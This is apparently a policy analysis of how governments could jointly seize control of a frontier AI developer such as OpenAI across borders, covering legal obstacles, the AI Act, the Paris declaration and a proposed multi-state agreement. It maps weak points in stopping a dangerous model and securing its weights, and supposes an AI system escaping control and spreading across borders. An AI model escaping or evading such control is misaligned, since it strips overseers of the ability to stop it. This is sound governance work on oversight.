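| Part of OpenAI | Where it is | What the American authority would do | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company | Delaware, with its head office in San Francisco | Replace the directors | Delay: the old managers ask foreign courts not to recognise the new ones |
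| Subsidiaries | Ireland, Britain and elsewhere | Use the parent's votes to replace local directors | Delay: local law requires notice, or ministers review the change of control |
| Research staff | London and Zurich, among other places | Give instructions through their employer | Delay: employment law limits suspensions; refuse: staff resign |
| European users' records | Under the control of the Irish subsidiary | Search them for evidence of misuse | Refuse: EU law restricts transfers to foreign authorities |
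| Weights on Microsoft's machines | Several countries, including in Europe | Order Microsoft to stop the dangerous model | Delay: a customer gets an injunction; act first: the European Commission restricts the model |
| Abu Dhabi data centre | United Arab Emirates | Stop the model and secure its weights | Refuse or act first: the Emirati government controls access to the site |
| Foreign investors | SoftBank in Japan and MGX in Abu Dhabi | Leave their shares alone | Delay: they sue, or ask their governments to object |

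The authority is most likely to succeed if it acts through the parent company. Courts generally let the law of a company's home country determine who runs it, so a British judge would probably accept the new directors. An English case supports this. In 1983 Spain nationalised Rumasa, a conglomerate that owned the sherry company Williams & Humbert. Under new management, Williams & Humbert sued in England over trade marks that had passed to a Jersey company under the former owners. The House of Lords let the case go ahead because the company was claiming its own property, not asking the court to enforce Spain's nationalisation.

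Replacing the directors of a subsidiary could still be slow. Under British company law, shareholders who want to dismiss a director at a meeting must normally give 28 days' notice, though the company's own rules can provide a quicker way. A developer could prevent this delay by writing rules for every subsidiary that let the parent dismiss directors immediately. Britain's National Security and Investment Act could cause a longer delay. It lets ministers review changes of control at companies in sensitive fields, including AI, and makes some unapproved acquisitions void. It is unclear how ministers would treat a temporary takeover by an allied government, so the two governments should settle this beforehand.

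Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection law, a foreign authority's demand for personal data is normally enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The American authority could stop a model without reading Europeans' conversations, but it might need them to find out who had misused the model.

Abu Dhabi is the weakest point. An order issued at 5 p.m. on a winter Friday in Washington would arrive there at 2 a.m. on Saturday. The United States could give the Emirati government a strong reason to cooperate by threatening to withhold export licences for more chips, but that threat would not recover a copy of the weights. Keeping the encryption keys in the United States would protect copies in storage, but not a model already running. A developer should therefore keep its most dangerous models out of countries that have not agreed in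 advance to help secure them.

A host government may also act before the home authority does. In October 2008 Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank with many British savers. A government that feared losing access to a model could similarly use whatever law was available to seize local machines.

### A British or European order against an American-owned developer

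Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British authority with takeover powers could reach its offices, managers and many of its researchers. However, the models run on Google's computers, and Alphabet could cut off the British staff's access within minutes. Britain would then control staff who could not stop the model they had helped to build. The takeover would work only with Alphabet's help or an American order.

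The European Commission has stronger powers over access to its own market. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If it asks OpenAI to restrict or recall a model and OpenAI refuses, it can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's third-quarter rate of revenue, about $40 billion a year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. That is a serious penalty, but OpenAI could respond by withdrawing the model from Europe and continuing to use it in California.

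An American court probably would not help, because Chapter 15 does not cover an order based on a model's danger. The American government could also act first. An export order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026 could stop European inspectors from examining a model.

Either authority could still order data centres on its own territory to stop running a model and preserve their copies of the weights, and it could question local staff. If it told the American authority before acting, the developer would have less time to move the weights elsewhere.

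### What existing agreements could carry

The international network of AI safety institutes is the natural place for technical cooperation. Governments launched it in 2024 and have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. They could agree on tests, so that a finding of danger in one country would be credible in another. The network has no power to stop a model, and it is less useful in the United States, where most frontier developers are, because CAISI, the American testing centre, has been weakened.

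The Paris Call of November 9, 2026 comes closer to the subject of takeovers. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments, researchers and developers also commit to sharing information and setting up early warning systems. But the text includes only a promise to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not the mechanism itself, which a takeover would need most.

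Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories of the declaration, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Government.nl lists nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain the difference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

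The AI Act provides a firmer basis, because it lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. The Commission could therefore share the results of an evaluation with Britain or the United States without a new treaty. However, the Commission has no partner in Washington with matching powers.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (Libnanews, 2026). The G20 endorsed the bank resolution standard, so this approach has worked before, but the United States and China would both have to agree to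 any AI standard.

### Why sharing is harder than in banking

Most governments want a global bank's failure to cause little disruption. *The Political Economy of Post-crisis International Standards for Resolving Financial Institutions* argues that the United States and Britain had an incentive to promote international rules on resolution, and links that incentive to the harm that can spread between connected financial systems. China also belongs to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), and China's largest banks follow the same standard.

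Governments have fewer shared interests when the company makes a powerful AI model than when it is a bank. A model that can find flaws in software is useful for attack as well as defence, so a rival might gain from an American developer's emergency if it could steal the weights during the confusion. Telling China which data centre was insecure could make the theft easier. The United States has reason to be careful even with allies, since each additional government that holds the takeover plan could leak it. Allies also have reason to be cautious, because the Pentagon might use a model they had helped to secure.

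The United States and China could still agree to warn each other if an AI system escaped control and might spread across borders. They would not need to reveal how the system worked or where its weights were. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise about accidental or unauthorised nuclear incidents, although they trusted each other very little.

### What a few willing states could agree

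A smaller group could go further. It might begin with Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan and Norway, with a place for the United States and for any other country that hosts a frontier developer's data centres. For each developer, the members could sign an agreement with these terms:

1. **Contacts:** each country names an official who can answer at any hour and who already has the necessary security clearance.
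2. **Information:** every member learns which essential services depend on the developer. Only the home authority and the country concerned know where a particular copy of the weights is.
3. **First 72 hours:** at the home authority's request, a member orders local data centres to stop the dangerous model, preserve the weights and prevent anyone from copying them.
4. **Recognition:** after that, the takeover has legal effect in each member state unless its authority refuses on published grounds, such as a threat to essential services or unfair treatment of local customers.
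5. **No private gain:** no member may keep a copy of the weights or use the emergency to recruit the developer's staff for its own projects.
6. **Costs:** the developer pays if it can, and the agreement says in advance how the members will divide any remaining bill.

The recognition term would require new laws, as would the 72-hour order in most countries. Governments could arrange the contacts and hold exercises much sooner. They should include data protection and export-control officials from the start, so that no agency has to negotiate to join the group during the emergency.

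Without the United States, the group could control only the model copies, staff and companies on its members' territory. A developer still could not avoid one member's order by moving a model to another member's data centres, and a future American authority that needed help abroad would have an agreement to join.
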